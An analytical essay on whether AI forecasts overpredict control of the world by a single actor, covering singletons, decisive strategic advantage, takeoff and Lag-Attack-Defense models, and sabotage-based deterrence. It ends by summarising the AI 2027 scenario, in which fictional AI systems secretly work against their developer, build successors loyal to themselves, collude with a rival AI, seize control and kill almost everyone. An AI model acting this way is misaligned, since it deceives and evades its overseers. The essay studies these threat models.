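# Do AI Scenarios Overpredict Control by a Single Actor?

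## What a singleton is and what overpredicting one would mean

Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) often write scenarios, which are detailed stories of how the technology develops and who ends up with power. Many of these stories end with one company, government or AI system in control of the world, and some readers think that ending comes up too often. The online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes a short version of this complaint, saying that most plausible scenarios in which human-level AI arrives within about five years lean heavily toward central control. In the hopeful ones, a government works closely with the AI laboratories or nationalizes them, and in the bleak ones, an AI system breaks loose and nobody can stop it.

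Being "in control of the world" means far more than leading an industry. Judging the complaint requires defining that control and knowing what evidence would show that forecasters expect it too often.

### Bostrom's definition

Such a world is usually called a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency has the power to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and the power to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An empire that dominates its neighbours but could lose a war to a distant rival lacks the first power, and a world assembly that nobody can abolish but that cannot collect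 a tax lacks the second.

The definition leaves open who or what the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) that no other entity could threaten or thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. For example, people might follow a moral code that requires them to favour other followers. Once enough people obey it and can check on each other, the holdouts gain by joining. If the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

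A singleton can also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might stay almost invisible while enforcing a few background conditions. All kinds of singleton share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. This opinion gives only limited support to AI takeover stories, because it covers every kind of singleton, has no deadline, and rests partly on the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. Someone who expects a world federation in 2500 would agree with Bostrom but could still find it far-fetched that one AI company will rule by 2035.

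### Unipolar outcomes and decisive advantages

A unipolar outcome is a future shaped by one dominant actor, and a multipolar outcome is a future shaped by several, none of which the others can subdue. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, uses the terms more narrowly, for futures with one superintelligent AI or with several. A unipolar outcome is not quite the same as Bostrom's singleton. If several equal powers founded a binding world federation by treaty, they would create a singleton, though none of them had defeated the rest. Many cases also fall between unipolar and multipolar, such as a handful of governments that each run a national AI project.

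A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that this depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from counterattack, both now and later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below a disastrous level, and that requires meeting several demanding technical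 conditions at once.

The holder of the advantage might use it to form a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a holder that uses its lead to stop every other AI program by force, which makes its dominance permanent. A holder might also choose not to do this. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarized Bostrom's later book on the subject for an online reading group, whose members argued over whether the United States could have dominated the world in 1945. One proposed that its monopoly on the atomic bomb may have been enough, had it attacked Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, and would have survived the loss of a few cities too. Whichever member was right, the United States did not try, and no singleton followed.

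Being ahead of rivals is a weaker condition still. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals who have only today's systems, but none over rivals one capability level behind.

### Four things that go by one name

When people say that one actor "controls AI", they may mean any of the following:

- one world authority, which is a singleton in Bostrom's sense;
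- one leading developer, a company whose models are the most capable of the day, by whatever margin and for however long;
- a concentrated market, in which a few sellers make most of the sales;
- centralized production, in which a few large plants make the product, however many people use it.

The meanings of "singleton" are easy to confuse. Under the heading "The Singleton Fallacy", *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues against the belief that one company would build human-level AI, price its competitors out and sell access to everybody else. That company would be a monopolist, but it would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense if it were still subject to a government it could not overthrow. Evidence that several vendors now compete therefore counts against the monopoly theory, but has much less bearing on whether a single authority will one day rule.

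Market concentration at least has a standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The recipe in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* is to square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares. The index is close to zero when many small firms share the trade, and it reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. Take two markets of five firms each:

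| Market | Calculation | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Five firms at 20% each | 5 × 20² = 5 × 400 | 2,000 |
| One firm at 60%, four at 10% each | 60² + 4 × 10² = 3,600 + 400 | 4,000 |

The number of firms is the same, but squaring gives the large share extra weight, so the index doubles. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is five in the even market and two and a half in the lopsided one.

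American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines*, they also presume harm from a merger that creates a firm with more than 30% of the market and adds more than 100 points to the index. A market split equally among five firms is therefore highly concentrated (an index of 2,000), while one split equally among six is not (1,667). The threshold is a judgment about competition and prices, not about who controls armies, so even a firm with the whole market (an index of 10,000) would not be a singleton on that basis.

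The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, forecasts concentration without a singleton. The office expects a few large firms to keep dominating the most advanced AI toward 2030, while many capabilities behind the frontier become commodities.

Suppose that five AI developers each have 20% of their market and all buy their chips from one manufacturer. The index is 2,000 for AI models and 10,000 for chips. Chip production is centralized while AI development is contested, so quoting only one of these figures would be misleading. The chip maker has real power because it can cut off a developer's chip supply, but it cannot tax the developer's country or defend its own factories against an army. The government where those factories are located can also require licenses for its exports or seize the factories. The chip maker, or more plausibly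 its government, would approach a singleton only if it could cut off every rival, stop anyone from building a substitute, and turn the resulting lead into security against attack.

The reverse case is a world with many AI companies and one state. If ten equal companies compete, the index is only 1,000, but the world is still a singleton if all ten answer to a government that no other power can resist. If that government is one of several that can resist one another, the outcome is multipolar, no matter how tightly it controls its own companies.

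It is hard to observe how tightly a government controls AI companies. Patell and Guest write that the US government could buy strategic capabilities from companies that stay independent, or could become more closely entwined with them. In the second case, counting companies could overstate the number of independent powers. Rivals may also assume close ties where few exist. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military analysts treated the skills of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

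The hardest case is a single AI model that runs everywhere. Grace observes that the copies of one system might together outperform all of humanity without any decisive strategic advantage, because different owners direct them and they do not act as a unit. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. It depends on the owners staying in control. If the copies came to pursue the same goals whatever their owners wanted, they could meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, since he counts agents who converge on the same values as an agency. To tell these cases apart, one would have to know the systems' goals, not just their market shares.

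### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one way the future could go, while a probability forecast assigns a probability to an event. *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), says that a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes scenarios as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods".

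Several official AI scenarios follow that rule. The Government Office for Science wrote five contrasting scenarios so that officials could stress-test policies, and treated their likelihood as out of scope. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four for the OECD, ranging from a stall in progress to an acceleration past human ability. They judged all four plausible and declined to assign probabilities. Scenarios like these cannot overpredict an outcome because they don't state how likely it is. If seven of ten ended in control by a single actor, that would show which outcomes the writers wanted to test, not that such control had a 70% chance of happening.

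Other scenarios are only partly forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with a co-author of that scenario, Lifland says the team wrote what it thought most likely on the most important points, then filled in details it knew to be improbable. He gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would have the particular goals the team chose for them. A critic can fairly treat the high-level claims in such a scenario as forecasts, but not the details.

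Lifland also warns against building a story from the most likely event at each step. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will never include it, but if the months are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A story made of likely steps can therefore follow an unlikely overall course.

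Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate probabilities of a unipolar outcome. In their simplest model, a first AI system prepares an attack on all rivals and a second prepares a defence. The outcome is unipolar if the attack time is shorter than the second system's lag behind the first plus its defence time. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might calculate a probability of at least 0.92. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, all in the same units and with modest spread, the probability is about 0.003. The formula therefore settles very little about how likely a unipolar outcome is, but two people who disagree can use it to identify which quantity they disagree about.

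### What would count as overprediction

Meteorologists measure over-forecasting with the frequency bias, which is the number of times an event was forecast divided by the number of times it occurred. In an invented example from the guide *Forecast verification*, forecasters predicted rain on 120 days of a year and it rained on 105, so the bias was 1.14. A bias above 1 means they predicted rain too often. For forecasts in percentages, the equivalent check compares the average probability with how often the event occurred.

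To apply this idea to AI, a critic needs a defined set of forecasts, chosen by a rule that ignores how they end. Otherwise the critic could select mostly takeover stories and treat their number as evidence of overprediction. The critic also needs the weight each forecast gives to control by one actor by a given date. Without a date, the prediction can never fail, because a multipolar world can always become a singleton later. Finally, the critic needs outcomes to compare with those weights, or good reasons to think the weights are wrong. To show that the overprediction is systematic, the critic must find errors that lean the same way across the set, not just one overconfident author.

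Nobody has yet seen how the arrival of AI far beyond human ability redistributes power, so the charge of overprediction can be tested only indirectly. Waiting for the outcome would help only a little, because there will be just one. Suppose one forecaster gives single control a 60% chance, another gives it 20%, and the future turns out multipolar. The first gave that result a 40% chance and the second gave it 80%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only two. A hundred AI forecasters predicting the same event would still have only one outcome to check their forecasts against, whereas a weather service has 365 a year.

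Writers may also have a good reason to dwell on an unlikely outcome. *Forecast verification* says that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event can be justified when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport. Writers who return to AI takeovers because the stakes are so high may be doing something similar, and this does not distort anyone's estimates as long as readers do not mistake the number of stories for a probability. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues only that multipolar futures are underexplored, which is a claim about attention. To show that forecasters' probabilities are too high, a critic would have to show that they do not follow from the forecasters' own assumptions, that those assumptions conflict with things people can already measure, such as how far the second-best developer trails the best, or that similar forecasts about earlier technologies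 were wrong for reasons that still apply.

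## The arguments that one actor ends up in control

The best-known argument that AI will put one actor in control comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asks whether one project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. To conclude that one would, a reader has to accept four premises:

- Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, is short compared with the leader's head start.
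- Rivals cannot copy the leader's advances fast enough to close the gap.
- A large lead in AI gives its holder overwhelming power over everyone else.
- The holder uses that power to form a singleton.

Bostrom presents the conclusion as a serious possibility. If someone gives each of the four premises a 70% chance, assuming that the ones above it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. At 90% each, it is about 66%.

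### A takeoff shorter than the lead

If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, but if it lasts many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. To gauge typical head starts, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The slower country trailed by roughly 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Six cases from a single rivalry are a small sample, but they suggest that whether one project gets through takeoff alone depends heavily on how fast takeoff is.

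A leader can also win when the takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example, each project's takeoff lasts a year, and the leader starts six months before the follower. Progress is slow for nine months, until the AI reaches the crossover point, where it contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone outside it does. It then reaches superintelligence in three more months. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches its crossover.

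Bostrom also gives a simple growth model that shows why a gap can widen. Outside effort alone would double the AI's capability every 18 months, but the AI adds effort of its own as it improves. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the AI is a thousand times more capable within 18 months. Applying the same formula to a follower six months behind gives these figures, with the leader's capability at crossover set to 1:

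| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

With outside effort alone, the ratio would stay at about 1.26 forever. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, drew the same contrast in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that exponential growth preserves existing ratios of power while faster growth widens any lead. His worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithmic discovery that its owner can immediately use to find all the other improvements first. Bostrom offers the growth model only as an illustration, and says its assumptions would fail when the AI approached physical limits, if not sooner.

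The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a more gradual takeoff. In Grace's reading group, he agreed that a very fast change would give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, partly because the world economy is so large. The group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The team would then be equivalent to a $10 trillion enterprise, which Christiano called a modest fraction of world output. After a 1,000-fold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Larger projects need smaller gains, however, and one that spends $100 billion would need only a 100-fold gain to reach $10 trillion.

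Another member objected that the team could steal what others produce instead of doing honest work. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets than that the firm would rob the world without serious consequences. He saw one way for a small company to jump ahead without a jump in capability. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely because other people would have to fail to see it coming.

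Grace argued that before the crossover, most of the improvement in the leading AI comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the AI.

### Whether rivals can copy

Copying helps followers catch up with a leader, but Bostrom thinks it may help them less if they fall too far behind. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist, who benefits from riding close behind the others but loses that shelter after falling too far back. A distant follower may not understand the leader's methods well enough to use them. The leader might also prevent leaks or sabotage its competitors.

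Some secrets have lasted a long time. China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of modern encryption in the early 1970s, several years before academics rediscovered and published them. Bostrom suggests that an AI project might keep secrets even better once it no longer relies on human staff whom competitors could bribe or hire away.

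The economist Robin Hanson took the opposite side in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that progress consists of many small innovations spread across many firms, and that these leak or get traded, so no single project can get far ahead of the whole economy. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarizes a similar position that he often heard from others. Its holders expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth shared through trade and theft, and coalitions that balance any frontrunner. They doubt that any single project could out-innovate everyone else combined.

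Kokotajlo replies that it would not have to. In his toy model, each project can use all public innovations plus its own unpublished ones. Suppose that the leader makes 12 innovations a month and nine rivals make 10 each, or 90 in total. If the rivals publish half of theirs and the leader publishes nothing, the leader gains 12 + 45 = 57 new innovations a month. Each rival gains the same 45 public ones plus 5 unpublished ones of its own, or 50. The leader pulls further ahead of each rival every month, even though it makes less than an eighth of all innovations.

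The result depends on the nine rivals staying divided. If they shared everything with one another and nothing with the leader, each would have 90 a month against the leader's 12. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be harder to organize than a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could gain a decisive advantage. This preserves the claim that one project could win, but a win by a coalition of nine developers would be very different from one company ruling the world.

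### A decisive lead in a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo's larger argument accepts Christiano's picture of the future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster" and still gives at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage. It has three steps:

1. Over the past 300 years, the strongest nation could on several occasions have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. One of his examples is naval power, where ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.
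2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it takes between 3 years and 0.3 years (about four months).
3. One AI project could stay that far ahead. Leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times, since people and institutions would stay much the same, and investors already fund AI companies through years of losses. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

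Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the argument rests on analogy. The first step compares a nation with a past world that cannot respond, but real rivals would see the new ships and start building their own. He is least sure of the third step. If AI also made spying ten times faster, the leader's secrets would last only a tenth as long.

Kokotajlo's arithmetic also leaves less margin than it appears to. He imagines a one-year lead that narrows to six months, and equates six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At a speedup of 10 to 100 times, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, and the lower end is well short of the 30 years he needs. His figure requires a speedup of 30 to 300 times, so progress must have accelerated further by then. He considers it reasonably likely in this story, but perhaps still not probable, that the leader would be able to take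 over.

### Turning a lead into power

To take control, an actor with better AI would still need a way to defeat its opponents' armies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the usual reasoning, in which an AI that can automate research would design new weapons as well as better AI, and the leader could then disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner states flatly that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage.

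*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, cripple a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not, perhaps because its AI could locate every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or because its missile defences could stop whatever survived a first strike. Only a strategic monopoly would support a singleton. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that rivals could thwart such weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

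Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. When Grace's reading group debated the same precedent, one member noted that a few hundred men had brought down an empire twice, in Mexico and in Peru. Others replied that the Spanish had carried diseases to which their opponents had no immunity, and that many local rebels had joined them. Kokotajlo answered years later that an AI would find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a world war. Such allies make a takeover easier to imagine, but the outcome would then depend on politics as well as technology.

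In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that people would be better able to defend themselves than AI 2027 assumes. That scenario, co-written by Lifland, has an ending in which AI systems kill everyone, partly with biological weapons. Buterin points out that even in this pessimistic scenario, people expect to have cures for cancer and aging, and the ability to upload minds, by 2029. Such technology would make them less helpless against an engineered disease than people are today. He admits that some of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but the scenario is set in a world with more advanced technology. He therefore considers what happens when both sides have the powers that AI brings.

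A commenter in the forum discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* replied that AI systems would build all the defensive technology in the scenario, and that the best of these systems are allied with one another. They could fail to build, or build badly, any defence that would prevent a takeover. The commenter concluded that Buterin's argument requires a much more multipolar world than the scenario describes, and doubted that more companies would provide one, since they would all train AI with similar methods and data. Buterin's objection is therefore weaker if the AI systems themselves are on the attacking side than if a human group uses AI to attack, because in the second case other groups would have AI they could trust.

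### Whether the holder would use it

Bostrom thinks the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 may have given the country a decisive military advantage, or the chance to obtain one. Prominent intellectuals, including the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for threatening or launching a first strike. The government did not do so, and Bostrom lists several reasons why human organizations hold back:

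- People rarely risk everything they have for a chance to double it.
- People follow rules and play social roles, and don't simply pursue the largest expected gain.
- Nobody knows what will follow an unprecedented and irreversible act.
- Conspirators must fear one another. If 60 people out of 100 seize power from the rest, 35 of the 60 could then exclude the other 25.
- Conquest by nuclear war would have had almost unthinkable moral, human and economic costs.

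Bostrom argues that these restraints might not apply to a superintelligent AI, which could act without fellow conspirators, have no preference for caution, and foresee the consequences better. The last restraint could also weaken for human leaders if their technology let them disarm every rival without killing anyone. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that even a leader with scruples might be tempted by a bloodless regime change. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* adds that if several groups held a decisive advantage one after another, at least one would probably use it to entrench its influence.

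However, the only historical case that comes close ended in restraint. A future leader might want to promise restraint in advance to avoid provoking a war. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise and find two obstacles. A government could pretend to be peaceful until it has the power to dominate, or it could make the promise sincerely and later change its mind or leave office. They conclude that the promise would be hard to believe if American dominance were certain, but easier to believe if rivals doubted that a decisive advantage was possible or that the United States was about to get one.

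### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn part of this dispute into a formula. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model describes two power-seeking AI systems and four durations:

- Takeoff time runs from a system's creation until it acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is the delay between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.
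- Attack time is how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and execute an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and execute a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers any rival that has not finished its defence, and it fails against any rival that has. Counting from the start of the first system's takeoff, the attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The second system's defence is ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. The outcome is unipolar if the attack comes sooner:

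takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

attack < lag + defence

To get probabilities, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each duration as a normally distributed quantity. The attacker's margin is lag plus defence minus attack, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the three squared standard deviations. The probability of a unipolar outcome is the probability that this margin is above zero. They give two cases, with standard deviations in brackets:

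| Lag | Attack | Defence | Average margin | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 (3.3) | about 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 (4.4) | about 0.003 |

In the top row, the second system has barely begun when the attack arrives. In the bottom row, the defence is ready at 18 and the attack comes at 30. These cases differ in both lag and attack time, so they do not show the effect of the lag alone.

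Suppose instead that an attack always takes 60 days and a defence always takes 20. With a lag of 30 days, the defence is ready on day 50, counting from the end of the leader's takeoff. That is ten days before the attack, so the outcome is multipolar. With a lag of 180 days, the defence is not ready until day 200, and the attacker wins easily. The tipping point is a lag of 40 days. If each of the three durations has a standard deviation of 10 days, the probabilities are as follows:

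| Average lag in days | Average margin in days | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −10 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.88 |
| 180 | 140 | about 1 |

Increasing the lag from 30 days to 60 triples the probability. Increasing it further hardly matters, and an estimate of the lag is of little use without an estimate of the attack time. A lead of weeks is enough if permanently disabling a rival takes a few days of hacking. But if it takes three years of building factories and weapons, a six-month lead is enough only if the defence takes more than two and a half years.

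#### Why takeoff time drops out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the cancellation seems to contradict Bostrom, who treats the length and shape of takeoff as central. In their simple model, a finished defence works however capable the attacker is, so a widening capability gap during takeoff makes no difference. They concede that the shape of takeoff would matter again if the odds of a successful attack depended on the two systems' relative capability. That assumption seems more realistic, because a defence designed by a much weaker system is likely to have holes.

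The cancellation also requires both takeoffs to last equally long. If the second system's takeoff lasts 50 days longer, perhaps because its developers spend more time on safety, the effect is the same as adding 50 days to the lag.

Speed can also matter indirectly, because more advanced systems attack and defend faster, while the lag may depend on the people who build them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The defence would be ready at 101, so the attacker just wins. If scarce resources make attack and defence take 50% longer, they take 150 and 75. With the same lag, the defence is ready at 126, and the defender survives. If attack and defence speed up but the lag doesn't change, the attacker benefits.

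#### Assumptions that favour the attacker

The formula assumes that the attacker can use the whole lag. If attack and defence take equally long, any lag is enough for a unipolar outcome. Several other assumptions also favour that outcome: the leader knows that it is first, it attacks as soon as it can, it faces only one opponent, and the two cannot make a deal.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax some of these assumptions in a richer version, where the leader weighs the value of victory against the harm from failure. Suppose, using invented values, that the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It then attacks if its chance of success is above 60%. If retaliation would lower the value of a failed attack to −1,000, it needs a chance above 1,060 ÷ 1,100, or about 96%. The leader in their earlier example, with a 92% chance of success, would attack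 in the first case but not in the second. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach the same general conclusion, that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

More rivals also help the defence, because the attacker has to beat all of them. If it has a 92% chance of beating each of five rivals and the results are independent, its chance of beating all five is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. The results might not be independent, since rivals that run the same software could share a weakness. A system that doesn't know whether it is first also has reason to defend, because another system might already be preparing an attack.

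Bargaining is harder to judge. Two systems could both gain by trading instead of fighting, but one has little reason to make concessions if the other can accept them and attack later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this problem is serious enough to justify leaving bargaining out of the basic model.

They also decline to apply the model to a conflict between AI and humanity, which they expect to look more like a conventional war. A high probability in their tables therefore means only that one AI system is likely to defeat another, not that the winner could go on to rule the world's governments.

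### Routes that need no race victory

One actor could also gain control without being first to build superintelligence and striking before anyone else can respond.

A country could outgrow the rest of the world. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, AI turns capital into labour, so national power will depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also expect AI research to lead to explosive industrial growth. Suppose a country with 25% of world output doubles its output every year while everyone else takes two years. Its share rises to about 73% after six years and 91% after ten. This requires no secret weapon, but the country has to keep growing faster for a decade, even though the rest of the world could buy or copy the same machines. If everyone doubles every year,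 its share stays at 25%. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a more forceful version, in which a country uses its AI lead to hinder its rivals' AI programs while it builds an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. Until it gains that military advantage, a much poorer rival with nuclear weapons could still refuse to obey.

A small group could use AI to seize a state. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by AI itself. Rulers and plotters have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or turn on their leaders. If AI systems did this work and obeyed only a few people, those people would need far fewer accomplices, and much of the mutual fear that Bostrom describes among conspirators would disappear. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI surveillance might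 make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Such a coup would give the group only one country, and to control the world it would have to seize a country that already dominates the others or dominate them afterwards.

Mergers and nationalization could leave fewer contenders. Bostrom expects governments to nationalize any project on their territory that seems close to takeoff, and he thinks a powerful state might steal or destroy projects elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a government program modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI. Mergers can also widen the leader's lead. If four developers are spaced two months apart and the top three merge, the gap between first and second place grows from two months to six, even if merging doesn't speed up the leader. But nationalization within one country doesn't remove foreign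 rivals, and a visible national program may prompt them to speed up.

States could also create a singleton by treaty. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its nuclear monopoly and an international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology. The great powers would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* centers on a modern counterpart, a regime in which the United States and China regulate AI together.

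AI might remove one obstacle to such agreements. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help monitor arms control and let countries make binding commitments. In the strongest version, the parties would build a common AI that enforces the treaty and that none of them can later change or switch off. If it could stop any challenge to the treaty, the result would be close to a singleton. A regulator that either government could leave at will would not qualify. The parties would have to trust the common AI before giving it that power, and Stalin's objection would apply again to the choice of who writes its instructions.

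### How sabotage could block a singleton

Most of these routes give rivals time to react. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would use this time to sabotage any project that seemed likely to produce a strategic monopoly. Rival states have reason to fear such a project whether it succeeds or fails, because success could let the state behind it dominate them and failure could release an AI that nobody controls. If every state knows its bid for dominance would provoke sabotage, none has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

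The threat has several levels, starting with spying to find out what the project is doing. Insiders or hackers could then tamper with the training data, the model or the chips so that the finished AI performs poorly. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which would help to hide the sabotage. If covert methods failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and in the extreme case bomb the building. Moving the data centre underground would offer limited protection, because hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would also make construction take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

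They use the same reasoning to argue against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because satellites could easily observe a large compound in the desert and China would not wait for the United States to finish and dictate terms.

Deterrence of this kind works only if rivals notice the project in time and agree on what counts as a threat. Nuclear powers can count missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are hard to count and that tests of them are imprecise. IAPS expects China to follow American AI development closely and with considerable skill. But Bostrom warns that governments could miss a breakthrough completely, particularly if it comes early or from a project designed to be secret. Rivals must also be willing to risk a war. Patell and Guest note that analysts differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues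 at the high end.

Sabotage can also help the leader. In the example with a 60-day attack and a 20-day defence, a leader with a 180-day lag wins. If its rival sets it back by 150 days, the lag falls to 30 days and the outcome becomes multipolar. But a leader that starts with a 30-day lag could set its rival back by 150 days, which would raise the lag to 180 days and let the leader win.

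## Who ends up in control in published AI scenarios

To see how often scenario writers choose a single winner, we can count the endings in a fixed set of scenarios. The 15 counted below come from three organizations. The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, wrote three: the two endings of *AI 2027* and a follow-up story. Eight come from RAND, an American policy research organization, and four from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. All come from prominent scenarios that follow AI far enough to show who ends up in power, but they are not a random sample of everything written on the subject.

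### The two endings of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote *AI 2027* with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, and published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start 3 to 9 months behind. The leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, trails by about six months until Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind. American companies together have 70% of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%.

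The story splits in the autumn of 2027, when researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Agent-5 does not attempt a coup, because people could probably still switch it off. It gives excellent advice, becomes indispensable to senior officials and gains complete control of OpenBrain's computers by mid-2028. The Chinese AI has different goals, but both systems would rather make a deal than fight. In 2029 they persuade their governments to replace them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which is supposed to look after both countries but actually serves the two AIs that built it. Consensus-1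 has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

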